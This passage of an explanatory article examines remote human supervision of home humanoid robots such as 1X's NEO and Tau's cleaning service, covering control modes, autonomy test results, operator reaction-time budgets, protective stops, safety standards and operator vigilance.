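# Remote human supervision of semi-autonomous robots in private homes

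## What remote operators of home robots do today

A remotely supervised home robot does housework partly by itself while a person elsewhere, the remote operator, watches, helps or steers it over a network, using the robot's cameras to see. Most of these robots are humanoids, about as tall as an adult, with two arms, two legs and jointed hands. In 2025 and 2026, a few companies began taking orders for them or sending them on cleaning visits. The companies use remote operators because the software still fails too often at ordinary chores, especially in unfamiliar homes.

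Whether a home is safe when someone supervises its robot remotely depends on what that person is doing, which varies a great deal between services and sometimes from one minute to the next. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that a county official named Mueller wanted a permit process for humanoid robots, partly so that the county would have data on fires and other safety issues.

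### Four ways of dividing the work

Suppose a robot has to move everything on a family's table into the dishwasher after dinner. The table has plates and cutlery on it, and a half-full glass of water near the edge.

In direct teleoperation, the operator continuously controls the robot's movements, often with a virtual-reality headset and a controller in each hand. The operator sees through the robot's head cameras, and the robot's arms follow the operator's. The operator makes every decision; in clearing a table, for example, these include which plate to take first, how to approach a glass, and whether to wait for a dog to move. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* points out that an ordinary consumer headset gives no physical sense of whether a surface is soft or hard, so the operator has to judge by eye, which makes the robot move slowly.

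Under shared control, the operator steers while software on the robot handles balance, grasping or collision avoidance. To pick up a glass, for example, the operator guides the robot's hand toward it, and the software keeps the robot upright or controls how the fingers close. This makes the work faster, but if the glass wobbles, it is harder to tell whether the operator or the software caused it.

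Under monitored autonomy, the robot does a task such as clearing a table by itself while the operator watches on video. If the robot's elbow drifts toward a glass, the operator can stop the robot or take over the arm. The rest of the time the operator only watches, which is a different kind of work from steering, and decades of research on human attention have found it difficult.

With on-call assistance, nobody watches the robot as it works. When its own software or a separate detector registers a problem, such as a dishwasher door that will not open, a request goes to an operator, who connects, looks around and resolves it. The weak point is that an undetected error triggers no request. Engineers call this a silent failure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a research roadmap for robots directed by general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a grasping routine that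 reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. It proposes that the software check the camera image before continuing.

The last two modes descend from supervisory control, an idea that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan developed from the 1960s onward, at first for machines working at a distance. A person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives information back, while the computer runs the loop from sensors to motors. Sheridan divided the person's job into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from what happened. The scheme suited places where signals took too long for direct steering, such as the deep sea and space. The same division of labor applies in homes, although the distances are much shorter.

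Remote supervision of housework robots predates the current wave of humanoids. In 2009 a small research group called Readybot revealed how its prototype cleaning robot worked. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots*, the robot, connected by broadband, ran by itself until it reached something tricky, such as a cabinet door, and then requested a human supervisor. The supervisor used an ordinary screen and mouse to view a 3D simulation of the robot and a video feed, and chose a prepared script of instructions, adjusted one or wrote a new one. The robot could clear a kitchen table and load a dishwasher. Its control software could handle one real robot and up to nine simulated ones. Tom Benson, the group's director, argued, much as companies do today, that human help would put robots into use much sooner because they could be cheaper and less sophisticated.

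### The services in 2025 and 2026

The robotics company 1X opened orders for a humanoid called NEO on October 28, 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's announcement, lists delivery to early buyers in 2026. If the robot does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times" (1X, *NEO*), both to finish the chore and to help the robot learn it. The owner can also pilot the robot from anywhere through a phone app and a headset.

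A NEO robot would therefore work in at least two ways, with an Expert during sessions and on its own software the rest of the day. It is unclear how much it can do on its own. On the order page, 1X promised early owners "basic autonomy." By October 2026, the company was describing NEO as working autonomously by default, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a survey of what robot makers disclose about their machines. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had not specified which functions would run without a person.

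In the best-known outside test of NEO, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot in October 2025. It fetched water from a refrigerator and loaded a dishwasher, but struggled to fold a sweater. An operator with a headset controlled it throughout, and Road to VR reports that it did none of the tasks autonomously. According to Token Runner's transcript, the operator told Stern through the robot's speaker that they were in a different room of the same building. The test therefore tells us almost nothing about the delays that would occur if the operator were in an office across the country from the house.

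1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said at the time that NEO would do most household tasks by itself once it shipped, with quality that would vary and improve. It is still hard for outsiders to check whether it does. In October 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a blogger's summary of the manufacturer's specifications, still described NEO as available for pre-order (Mchunu, 2026).

Tau Robotics has sold housekeeping visits by humanoid robots in San Francisco since late July 2026, charging $30 an hour and inviting customers from a waitlist. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* lists the chores as vacuuming, wiping counters, emptying trash and clearing light clutter, with ladders, medication and cash off limits. According to Tau's website, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, "One trained operator controls the robot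 during your visit". The operator is a background-checked employee who works at Tau's own facility and watches the live video for the whole visit. Software assists with balance and motor control, so the basic arrangement is shared control.

Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reported in December that the operator decides during a visit when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over. While the robot vacuums by itself, the operator supervises it, which is monitored autonomy, but may be steering it again a moment later. Tau usually sends two robots to a clean, each with its own operator, and an adult must be home throughout. Its website now also lists Los Angeles.

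Gatsby, a San Francisco competitor that started in May 2026, charges a flat $150 a visit. Reports conflict on whether it uses remote operators. PYMNTS says the service runs with no live human operator, and The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* repeats the company's statement that it completed a fully autonomous clean in May. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that the robot worked alone in the apartment for about three hours, but adds that, according to Gatsby, a remote operator can take control for harder parts of a job. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one visit may have needed no help even if the service keeps operators on call. The reports don't explain whether anyone watches the robot between calls for help or what triggers a call, which is the important information for safety.

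Promotional videos often don't make clear whether a robot is acting autonomously or a person is controlling it. In October 2026, Token Runner examined ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partially labeled, five had no labels, and Token Runner could not check the last. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley who doubts that home humanoids are ready, said that viewers of Tau's recorded clips cannot know whether there is a person behind the scenes.

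### How far the robots get alone

Adcock (2026), chief executive of the California humanoid robot maker Figure, announced on September 17 that the company had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without any new training. The same day, Figure published the results on its site as *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Token Runner quotes the page's central claim: "Index pretraining alone increased zero-shot success from 9% to 56%."

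Index is Figure's large dataset of human behavior, and pretraining means that the robot's neural network learned from it before learning from examples of the particular chores. "Zero-shot" means that the homes, toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores, though the robot had learned the chores themselves in other places. For comparison, Figure trained a second version with the same design and chore data but no pretraining, and tested both under the same conditions. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the study, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart.

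| Chore | Successes without pretraining | Successes with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the first total, though 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

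The testers scored strictly, failing a run if one toy was left on the floor or a folded towel missed the basket. They also aborted any run in which a person had to step in for safety, and counted it as a failure. This is much better evidence than a film of one good run, such as the four-minute dishwasher sequence in *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's page on its previous model. But the company was still testing its own product, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry deny the model generalizes at all.

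Taken at face value, the result is a large improvement, but it still leaves people with plenty of work. If success at each chore were independent of the others, a household that asked for all three would get them all done about one time in six (0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67 ≈ 0.17). As for safety, the count of 183 failures with pretraining does not separate stray toys from cases where somebody had to stop the robot, which would matter far more to a household. The scoring rule also depends on a person being close enough to intervene. So even this test, the strongest evidence of autonomy in unfamiliar homes, was supervised, and its success rate does not measure what would have happened without supervision.

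### The makers' case for operators

Given these numbers, the companies have a good argument for keeping people involved, partly because operators let robots do useful work now. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told a local television station that today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid. With operators' help, Tau's robots can still wipe customers' counters. Without operators, customers would have no service until robots became fully autonomous, however many years that takes.

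Operators also handle situations the robot wasn't trained for. Homes differ in many small ways, and Grid Robotics notes that learned robot controllers can still perform worse when the scene or the instruction changes. A person who has never seen a particular latch can usually work out how to open it. Without that help, the robot may give up, or keep trying and break the latch.

Each session also records what the cameras saw and what the operator did in response, which is the data a robot needs to learn the chore. PYMNTS reports that simulation is a poor substitute because it still doesn't reproduce the physics of grasping real objects well, and that robotics companies now spend more than $100 million a year on real-world recordings. Børnich told the *Journal*, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". On this view, operators are a temporary expense because their work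 trains the robots to do without them, and households that accept operators early help improve the robots for later users.

I find nothing to fault in that as a case for usefulness.

 

Having a remote operator is not enough to show that a home robot is safe. An operator whose job is to finish chores and produce good training examples may also notice a child walking into the room, but that depends on the operating mode and on where the operator is looking. *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Børnich has argued the service is safer than a human cleaner because 1X monitors its operators. Monitoring addresses worries about theft or snooping, but not whether the operator can stop an arm in time. 1X's other early precautions do more to prevent physical harm, and they do not rely on the operator. The robot handles nothing hot, heavy or sharp, and homes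 with young children do not qualify at first.

Cost also discourages close attention. Tau has to pay an operator for every hour of service it sells. The Gadgeteer suggests watching for the point at which Tau's operators monitor more visits than they drive, because the service would then begin to look like a scalable product.

### What meaningful oversight requires

To protect people from a particular danger, a remote operator must be able to see it, understand it, and act in time, and must have the authority and tools to change the outcome.

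A remote operator sees only what the robot's cameras cover, and only while watching. A toddler who comes up behind the robot may be outside every camera's view. The operator may also have no sound. Tau keeps its robots' microphones off, so its operators would not hear a parent shout. With on-call assistance, the operator sees nothing until a request arrives. A NEO owner who has booked an Expert for one afternoon has no reason to assume that one is watching at other times.

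An operator can misread a scene even when the video is clear. They may not be able to tell whether a glass holds water or drain cleaner, or whether a man on the sofa is asleep or ill. An operator who has been steering for ten minutes knows what the robot is holding and where it was going, but one who has just connected has to work that out from video of an unfamiliar home.

The time budget is the fixed interval between the first visible sign of a danger and the harm. In that time, the image has to reach the operator, the operator has to notice the danger and decide what to do, the command has to travel back, and the robot has to stop moving. If these steps take too long, the operator's skill makes no difference, so robots also need automatic protection. Grid Robotics proposes a fast monitor, separate from the slower reasoning software, that can stop or slow the robot under preset rules, such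 as when a person enters its workspace.

An operator's authority covers both what the company permits and what the controls can do. Tau's operator can take over at will, and anyone in the home can stop the visit. An operator who needs a manager's approval to halt a job, or who sees a resident collapse but has no way to call for help, can only watch. Stopping the robot must also leave it in a safe condition, since a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step will fall on whatever is beside it.

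A remote operator may have time to prevent one accident but not another within the same minute. If the robot is carrying a plastic bowl toward a hot stove, an attentive operator has several seconds to turn it around. But once the robot's elbow has knocked a glass off a table, the operator can only keep the robot and any nearby toddler away from the pieces.

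## Deciding which dangers a remote operator can stop in time

A remote operator may have time to save a bowl from the stove but not to stop a glass from hitting the floor, because the glass falls a few seconds too quickly for the operator to react. A company can estimate these times before the first visit and work out which accidents its operators could prevent.

Planners can start by listing what could go wrong in the rooms where the robot will work. For each danger, they estimate the time budget and add up the delays before an intervention by the operator, the robot's own safety system or a person at home would take effect. They then assign the danger to one whose total delay fits within the budget. If none fits, the robot should not do that chore while people are around.

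### Adding up the delays

If a child walks up to a robot whose arm is moving across a counter, software has to compress the video and send it over the network before a remote operator can see the child. The operator then has to notice the child, which tends to take longer after half an hour of uneventful video. The operator's command then has to pass through the robot's control software before the arm starts to brake.

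The values below are assumptions for a good connection and an attentive operator. They are not measurements of any company's service.

| Delay | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Camera, encoding and network, until the picture is on the screen | 0.2 s |
| Noticing and deciding | 1.0 to 1.5 s |
| Command to the robot | 0.1 s |
| Braking | 0.3 s |
| Total | 1.6 to 2.1 s |

An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second stays at full speed for 1.3 to 1.8 seconds after the child first becomes visible, covering 0.65 to 0.9 m. If it then slows evenly, it travels another 7 or 8 cm before stopping. The total is roughly 0.7 to 1.0 m, which is more than the depth of a kitchen counter.

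Noticing the danger and deciding what to do take up more than 60% of the total response time. A perfect network would save only 0.3 seconds, so moving the operator from across the country to the next room would save no more than that.

The machine's share still needs measuring, because it is easy to underestimate. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of remotely controlled robot work, gives a formula for the delay between an operator's movement and the sight of its result:

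T(total) = T(command) + T(processing) + T(slowest body part) + T(video)

The third term is the response time of the slowest-responding part the task needs, often the gripper, waist or base. If the robot has to step back, a slow base delays it even if the arm is fast. The team found that some smoothing filters, which steady the operator's shaky hand movements, take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but make the robot lag by over 200 milliseconds at certain speeds of movement. Adding up the software's running times would miss this lag. The team recommends measuring the time from the operator's input to the robot's actual motion.

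Researchers often skip that measurement. *Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024), a review of systems for controlling robots remotely through headsets and similar displays, found that 49% of studies did not consider delay and another 23% mentioned it without giving a figure. Most of the studies that measured it reported less than 500 milliseconds, and a few reported more than a second. For a safety calculation, a company should use the worst delay it expects during a visit, because the delay is much longer than average when the video freezes.

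### What delay does to remote control

Delay also changes how people steer. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1964), an MIT doctoral thesis, examined how people handle objects through a delayed connection. In one of Thomas Sheridan and Ferrell's experiments, participants used a remote hand that could move in two directions to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the hand clearly. They settled on a strategy that became known as "move and wait", in which they made a short movement, stopped, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and corrected it. The task took longer as the delay grew because every correction required another wait. With a one-second delay, six corrections add at least six seconds.

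The strategy also worked for more complicated movements. In *Factorial study of remote manipulation with transmission of time delay*, Black (1971) gave three people an arm with six degrees of freedom and delayed their view by 3.5 seconds using videotape. They could still do three manipulation tasks, each in a large and a small version. The delay added the most time to the parts that needed the most precision.

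People seem to adopt a move-and-wait strategy without instruction. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began moving and pausing in the early trials, so the researchers had to impose a time limit and a set pace to prevent it.

Move and wait, in which the operator moves the arm and then waits for the delayed picture, suits much of housework because objects such as a mug on a shelf stay still during the wait. It fails when something else in the room is moving, such as a cat, because the picture shows where the cat was a moment ago.

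More recent experiments use delays closer to those of an ordinary internet connection. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with an average age of 23 to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy both showed their first statistically significant drop between 200 and 300 milliseconds. But average speed fell as delay increased, and a comparison of ten people can easily miss a small decline at shorter delays, so the threshold shows where the problem becomes obvious and should not be treated as a safe limit.

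How much delay matters depends largely on the task. In the Maniformer tests, operators moved a simulated robot hand to targets of different sizes, with ten trials per condition. For a 2 cm target, the average time rose from about 13 seconds to 26 with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, and to about 62 with an extra 800. Once the delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further made little difference. *ExtremControl* (2026), a study of a fast control system for humanoids, compared quick and slow tasks over ten trials each. As delay increased, the share of ping-pong balls that the operator returned through the robot fell from 80% to 20%, while the time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. Most chores are more like stacking cubes, but catching a plate as it slides off a rack is more like ping-pong.

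Surgery has stricter limits on delay. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) cites reports that surgeons began to consider an operation unsafe at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and that instruments overshot their targets with as little as 50 milliseconds. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026), which tested delays of 100, 250 and 400 milliseconds, cites an upper limit of 330 to 500 milliseconds. The real robot's targets in that study were 10 to 30 mm away. An overshoot of a few millimeters can damage tissue, but it hardly matters when a robot is putting towels in a basket, so the surgical limits are too strict for much housework. They may also be too lenient for a kitchen with a toddler in it, because a toddler, unlike a patient on an operating table, can run in front of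 the robot.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which lane keeping was reliable up to about 150 milliseconds of one-way image delay and collapsed by 225. An automatic controller did the steering, so the experiment cannot show how a person would have adapted. A robot wiping a table can also use move and wait, stopping whenever its operator is unsure, which a car on a road cannot do. The sharp decline between 150 and 225 milliseconds is therefore weak evidence about chores, though it is more relevant to a robot walking down a hallway under continuous remote steering.

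*From Canada to Japan* (Capy, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to remote housework. At a Canadian university, 24 people aged 18 to 28 used handheld controllers to make a robot arm move a bottle 40 cm. Each person did this once with a robot in the same room and once with a robot in Japan, about 10,000 km away, watching both on a monitor through a video call. The delay to Japan averaged about one second and sometimes rose. Participants had roughly three minutes per attempt, and 96% finished with the local robot, compared with 75% with the remote one.

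The researchers were mainly interested in how participants felt about the robots. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload or perceived safety between local and long-distance operation, and the team concluded that long-distance operation could be a viable alternative to local control. That is reasonable for moving a bottle slowly, but the experiment did not test safety. The robots were also different models and held different bottles in different ways, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap in completion came from the delay.

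The study's two ways of stopping the robot are more useful to a household than its questionnaires. Participants had to hold down a trigger to keep the robot moving, so letting go signaled it to stop. A researcher also stood beside each robot, ready to press an emergency button without any network delay. If the network delay in the worked example were a one-second round trip instead of 0.3 seconds, the operator's total would rise to between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds, and the arm would travel more than a meter.

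All these experiments measured how well people perform a task they are already concentrating on, not how quickly an operator stops the robot when a child appears unexpectedly. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, a robot may be pleasant to steer, but its operator may still stop it about a second and a half too late to prevent a collision.

### Sorting household dangers

A child reaching into the robot's path leaves very little time to stop it. ISO 13855, the industrial machinery standard for how far protective sensors must be from a machine, multiplies the total stopping time by a person's approach speed. It uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, then adds an allowance for how far a hand can get past the sensor undetected. With the operator's 1.6 to 2.1 seconds, the hand would have to be at least 3.2 to 4.2 m away when it first became visible. Few kitchens have that much space,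 so the operator cannot be the safeguard against this danger.

If the drain is blocked, a 15-liter sink under a tap delivering 8 liters a minute takes nearly two minutes to overflow. A second of network delay doesn't matter here, but stopping the robot doesn't help, because somebody has to turn off the tap. Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to walk back and another 26 to position its hand, which is how long the Maniformer team's operators took with a small target and 200 milliseconds of extra delay. The operator then has a little over a minute to notice the water. That is plenty of time for someone watching the sink, but the operator can't see the water if the robot has gone to the living room with its cameras.

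The time budgets in the next table are rough estimates for an ordinary home, and a company would need to replace them with its own.

| Danger | First visible sign | Time budget | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's hand closes on a finger | Finger enters the gap | Under 0.3 s | Force limit in the hand |
| Glass falls from a counter | Glass tips over | About 0.5 s | Keeping the arm away from the edge |
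| Child reaches into the path of the arm | Hand moves toward the arm | 0.2 to 1 s | Speed and force limits, protective stop |
| Robot loses its balance beside someone | Robot sways | About 1 s | Balance software, distance from people |
| Robot walks toward a staircase | Robot turns toward the top step | 2 to 5 s | Robot's own sensors, then the operator |
| Robot carries a plastic bowl to a hot stove | Robot turns toward the stove | 3 to 10 s | Operator |
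| Sink overflows | Water rises in the sink | About 2 min | Operator or person at home |
| Pan stays on the heat | Burner is on with nobody cooking | Several minutes | Person at home or operator |

The table includes a falling glass because nobody can stop one in time: a drop of 0.9 m takes a little over 0.4 seconds. Prevention has to come earlier, for example from a rule that keeps the robot's elbow away from the edge of a counter, or from an operator who sees the glass and moves it before starting the task.

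The operator's attention makes the most difference in the middle rows. When a robot turns toward a staircase, the operator has two to five seconds to stop it. An operator who is already watching needs 1.6 to 2.1 seconds and can stop it, but one who was checking another screen may not. Relying on the operator alone would be a mistake when a danger allows only a second more than the best-case response time.

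Stopping the dangers in the last two rows depends on whether anyone is watching. Under on-call assistance, a pan can burn for ten minutes without triggering a request for help, because the robot has not failed at anything.

### What has to work without the operator

For the shortest time budgets, the robot has to be safe without anyone intervening. Limits on speed and force are the most dependable protection because they work without first detecting a person. Halving the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s halves the distance it travels during the operator's delay, to between 0.36 and 0.49 m. It also cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter, since kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, but it makes the chore take longer.

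The force a robot exerts depends partly on how its control software responds to resistance. Under stiff position control, a robot pushes toward the commanded position even against an obstacle. Under compliant control, the arm gives a little, like a spring. The Maniformer team compared the two with experienced operators, running 30 trials of each of four tasks in each mode. On sample runs, compliant control reduced the peak force in opening a door from 120.5 newtons, about the weight of a 12 kg object, to 34.6, and in wiping a whiteboard from 94.4 to 29.2. The compliant arm completed every trial, while the stiff one failed in 17% of the door trials and 20% of the wiping trials. In stacking blocks, which involves little contact, the force was about the same in both modes. The measurements do not show what happens when a moving arm hits a person, where much of the force can arrive before any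 software reacts.

A protective stop deals with the dangers that the robot's sensors can detect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Siemens, gives an unusually detailed breakdown of how long such a stop takes on a humanoid. The engineers had a two-legged Unitree G1 pick up and put down small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m work area. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through it, guarded the open side.

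| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4 to 10 ms |
| Controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms |
| Wireless signal reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, with a cutoff at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300 to 1,000 ms |

The automatic chain normally takes at most about 0.12 seconds to start slowing the robot, while the remote operator takes 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. The engineers give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, but their figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless signal takes as long as the cutoff allows.

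Almost all of that is the robot stopping itself. The 0.3 seconds of braking assumed earlier is reasonable for an arm on a stationary robot, but it is the best case for a walking robot. If braking takes up to a second, as in the Siemens figure, the operator's worst total rises from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. If a person is walking toward the robot, even the automatic stop would need about 1.8 m of clear space by the ISO 13855 rule, and a hallway may be only 1 m wide. The robot therefore needs to walk slowly near people, even if it has excellent sensors.

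A home also has no light curtain, so a robot there has to depend on sensors it carries. The Siemens robot had one such sensor, an obstacle detector that used laser ranging to stop it before a collision, but the engineers left it out of their safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

Once the robot has stopped, it should stay stopped until someone has checked the area. The Siemens system required a person to clear the obstruction and confirm before the robot could move again. In a home, that person might be the operator, who would need to look around through the cameras first, since a child who triggered the stop may still be beside the robot's leg. The software also needs to check the robot itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that before starting a conflicting movement, the system must not only cancel the old one but also confirm that it has ended and that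 the body is in a suitable holding position.

#### When the connection drops

If a robot loses its connection, the operator can no longer control it, and it may be in the middle of a movement. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if an expected message does not arrive. Ding and colleagues tested theirs by cutting the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

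Twelve successes are encouraging but prove little about rare failures. A robot that fell in one out of five disconnections would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12 trials. A service that makes thousands of visits a year would need far more tests, on carpets and thresholds as well as a factory floor.

Standing still is also not always safe. The robot may be holding a full saucepan, blocking the only way out of a kitchen or gripping a drawer that a child is leaning on. The Siemens engineers acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that an interruption during handling may leave the object in an uncertain state. Companies should therefore choose a fallback for each chore. A robot carrying a light box might stand still and keep holding it, while one beside a doorway might step aside and sit down.

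When the connection is lost, no one is covering the dangers that the table assigns to the operator. If the robot has just turned on a tap, its fallback should include turning the tap off, or at least alerting someone at home. A robot that cannot do either should not turn on taps when its connection is unreliable.

#### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

On most industrial machines, an emergency stop can work by using switches to cut power to the motors. The machine then comes to rest and stays there without electricity or software. Safety engineers can calculate how often the switches are likely to fail and certify the result.

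A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, and one as tall as an adult can fall on anyone within roughly its own height. The safety rules treat a machine without power as safe, but a walking humanoid is safe only while its balance software works, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. They do not claim that their own robot meets the highest safety ratings from end to end, because nobody has established how often that software fails.

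Stopping too hard can also make the robot fall. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The halt therefore took from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and a safety calculation should use the longer time.

One way to reduce the risk is to keep the robot out of states from which it could not stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a prepared fallback program can reliably bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. They train a neural network to detect whether the robot is still inside this envelope, so that the fallback can start in time. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote that paper, point out that such a network provides a probability of stopping safely, not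 the kind of guarantee that certification requires.

If a legged robot's emergency stop button cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person who pressed it. The button should instead make the robot stop while keeping its balance, so that it can sit or kneel before its motors switch off. A robot on a broad wheeled base avoids much of this problem because it can stay upright without power.

### What the safety standards cover

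Certification to any of the three most commonly cited standards does not yet let a buyer skip these calculations for a remotely supervised humanoid in a home.

The most relevant standard is ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and professional use, including their physical contact with people. The current edition dates from 2014. The Serbian standards body ISS records that the final draft of a replacement was registered on July 24, 2025, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lists it as in the approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarizes a guide for European buyers of humanoids, reports that the replacement was still unpublished in September 2026. The guide covers five ISO texts meant to address the safety of humanoid and legged robots and reports that none had been published.

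ISO 25785-1 addresses the falling problem for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an earlier stage than ISO 13482 has reached, and Le Fil Robotique reports no announced publication date. It will apply only to industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and the draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Both limits would exclude a humanoid that an operator walks around somebody's apartment.

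UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) dates the current edition to April 16, 2025. Its scope includes commercial service robots that can keep operating without a trained person intervening. Tau's cleaning robots do not appear to fit that description, because they depend on a trained operator throughout the visit. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that the testing company UL Solutions gave Tally, a shop robot, its first UL 3300 certificate for a mobile robot used among the public. The tests covered fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement, but they do not show how well a remote operator could prevent an accident.

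Manufacturers can still get useful certificates now. UL Solutions offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482 on its *consumer and commercial robots* page. A certificate can show that an independent laboratory has examined the battery or the protective stop, so a company with one deserves more confidence than a company without. A buyer should ask which edition of the standard the certificate refers to, and whether the tests included a lost connection and a stop in mid-step. The answers may be disappointing for a while, because Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key standards was lagging behind the technology.

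### The person at home as a second stopper

Tau requires an adult to stay home throughout a visit, and anyone there can end it, so the household has someone who can act without relying on a network. The Gadgeteer reports that customers cannot hand over a key, leave one in a lockbox or share a door code instead.

A resident is not much faster than an operator at preventing a sudden collision. If noticing and deciding take the same assumed 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, pressing a button already in hand takes 0.5 seconds, and braking takes 0.3 seconds, the resident needs 1.8 to 2.3 seconds to stop the robot. If the button is on the robot's back and the resident is across the room, stopping it takes several seconds more. So having an adult in the room does not make it safe for a fast arm to work beside a toddler.

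The resident is better placed than a remote operator to stop slower dangers. They can smell burning, hear water running in another room and see a child coming up behind the robot. They can turn off a tap in a few seconds, while an operator has to walk a robot back to the sink. Above all, the resident can still act after the connection has dropped.

Tau's rule, however, requires the adult to be home but not to supervise. An adult who is in the shower or on a work call upstairs complies with it. The operator and the resident may each assume that the other is watching the kitchen. Ending the visit also costs the customer the $30 fee unless Tau decides to refund it, which gives the resident a small reason to hesitate when something merely looks odd. A free pause button would be better because the resident could stop the robot before knowing whether there was a problem.

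Some people cannot be relied on to stop the robot. A young child has the right to end the visit under Tau's terms, but may not recognize a danger or know how to stop the robot, and is often the person in danger. A frail resident may be unable to reach the button or step out of the way of a falling robot. Capy and colleagues hope that remotely operated robots will help care for older adults, but their experiment used healthy young operators and put a researcher beside each robot. An older person living alone would have no one beside the robot.

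A household robot may also work while everyone is out, when its arm can't hurt anyone but no one is there to smell a burning pan. The chores it is allowed to do should therefore depend on who is home. It can fold laundry in an empty apartment, but anything involving heat or running water should wait until a capable adult is home. If a toddler is in the kitchen and the only adult is upstairs, the robot should keep its arms still unless its speed limits, force limits and protective stop are good enough to protect the child without anyone intervening.

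## Keeping operators alert and informed

Allowing 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for an operator to notice a child and decide to stop the robot assumes that the operator is looking at the screen and following the chore. Under monitored autonomy, the operator may have spent the past hour watching the robot put towels in a basket. Psychologists have found several reasons why people do this kind of work badly. A shift manager needs to distinguish between these reasons because a rest break helps with some and does almost nothing for others.

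### Detection falls during a watch

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the 1940s, after British radar operators in aircraft had been missing German submarines. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps.

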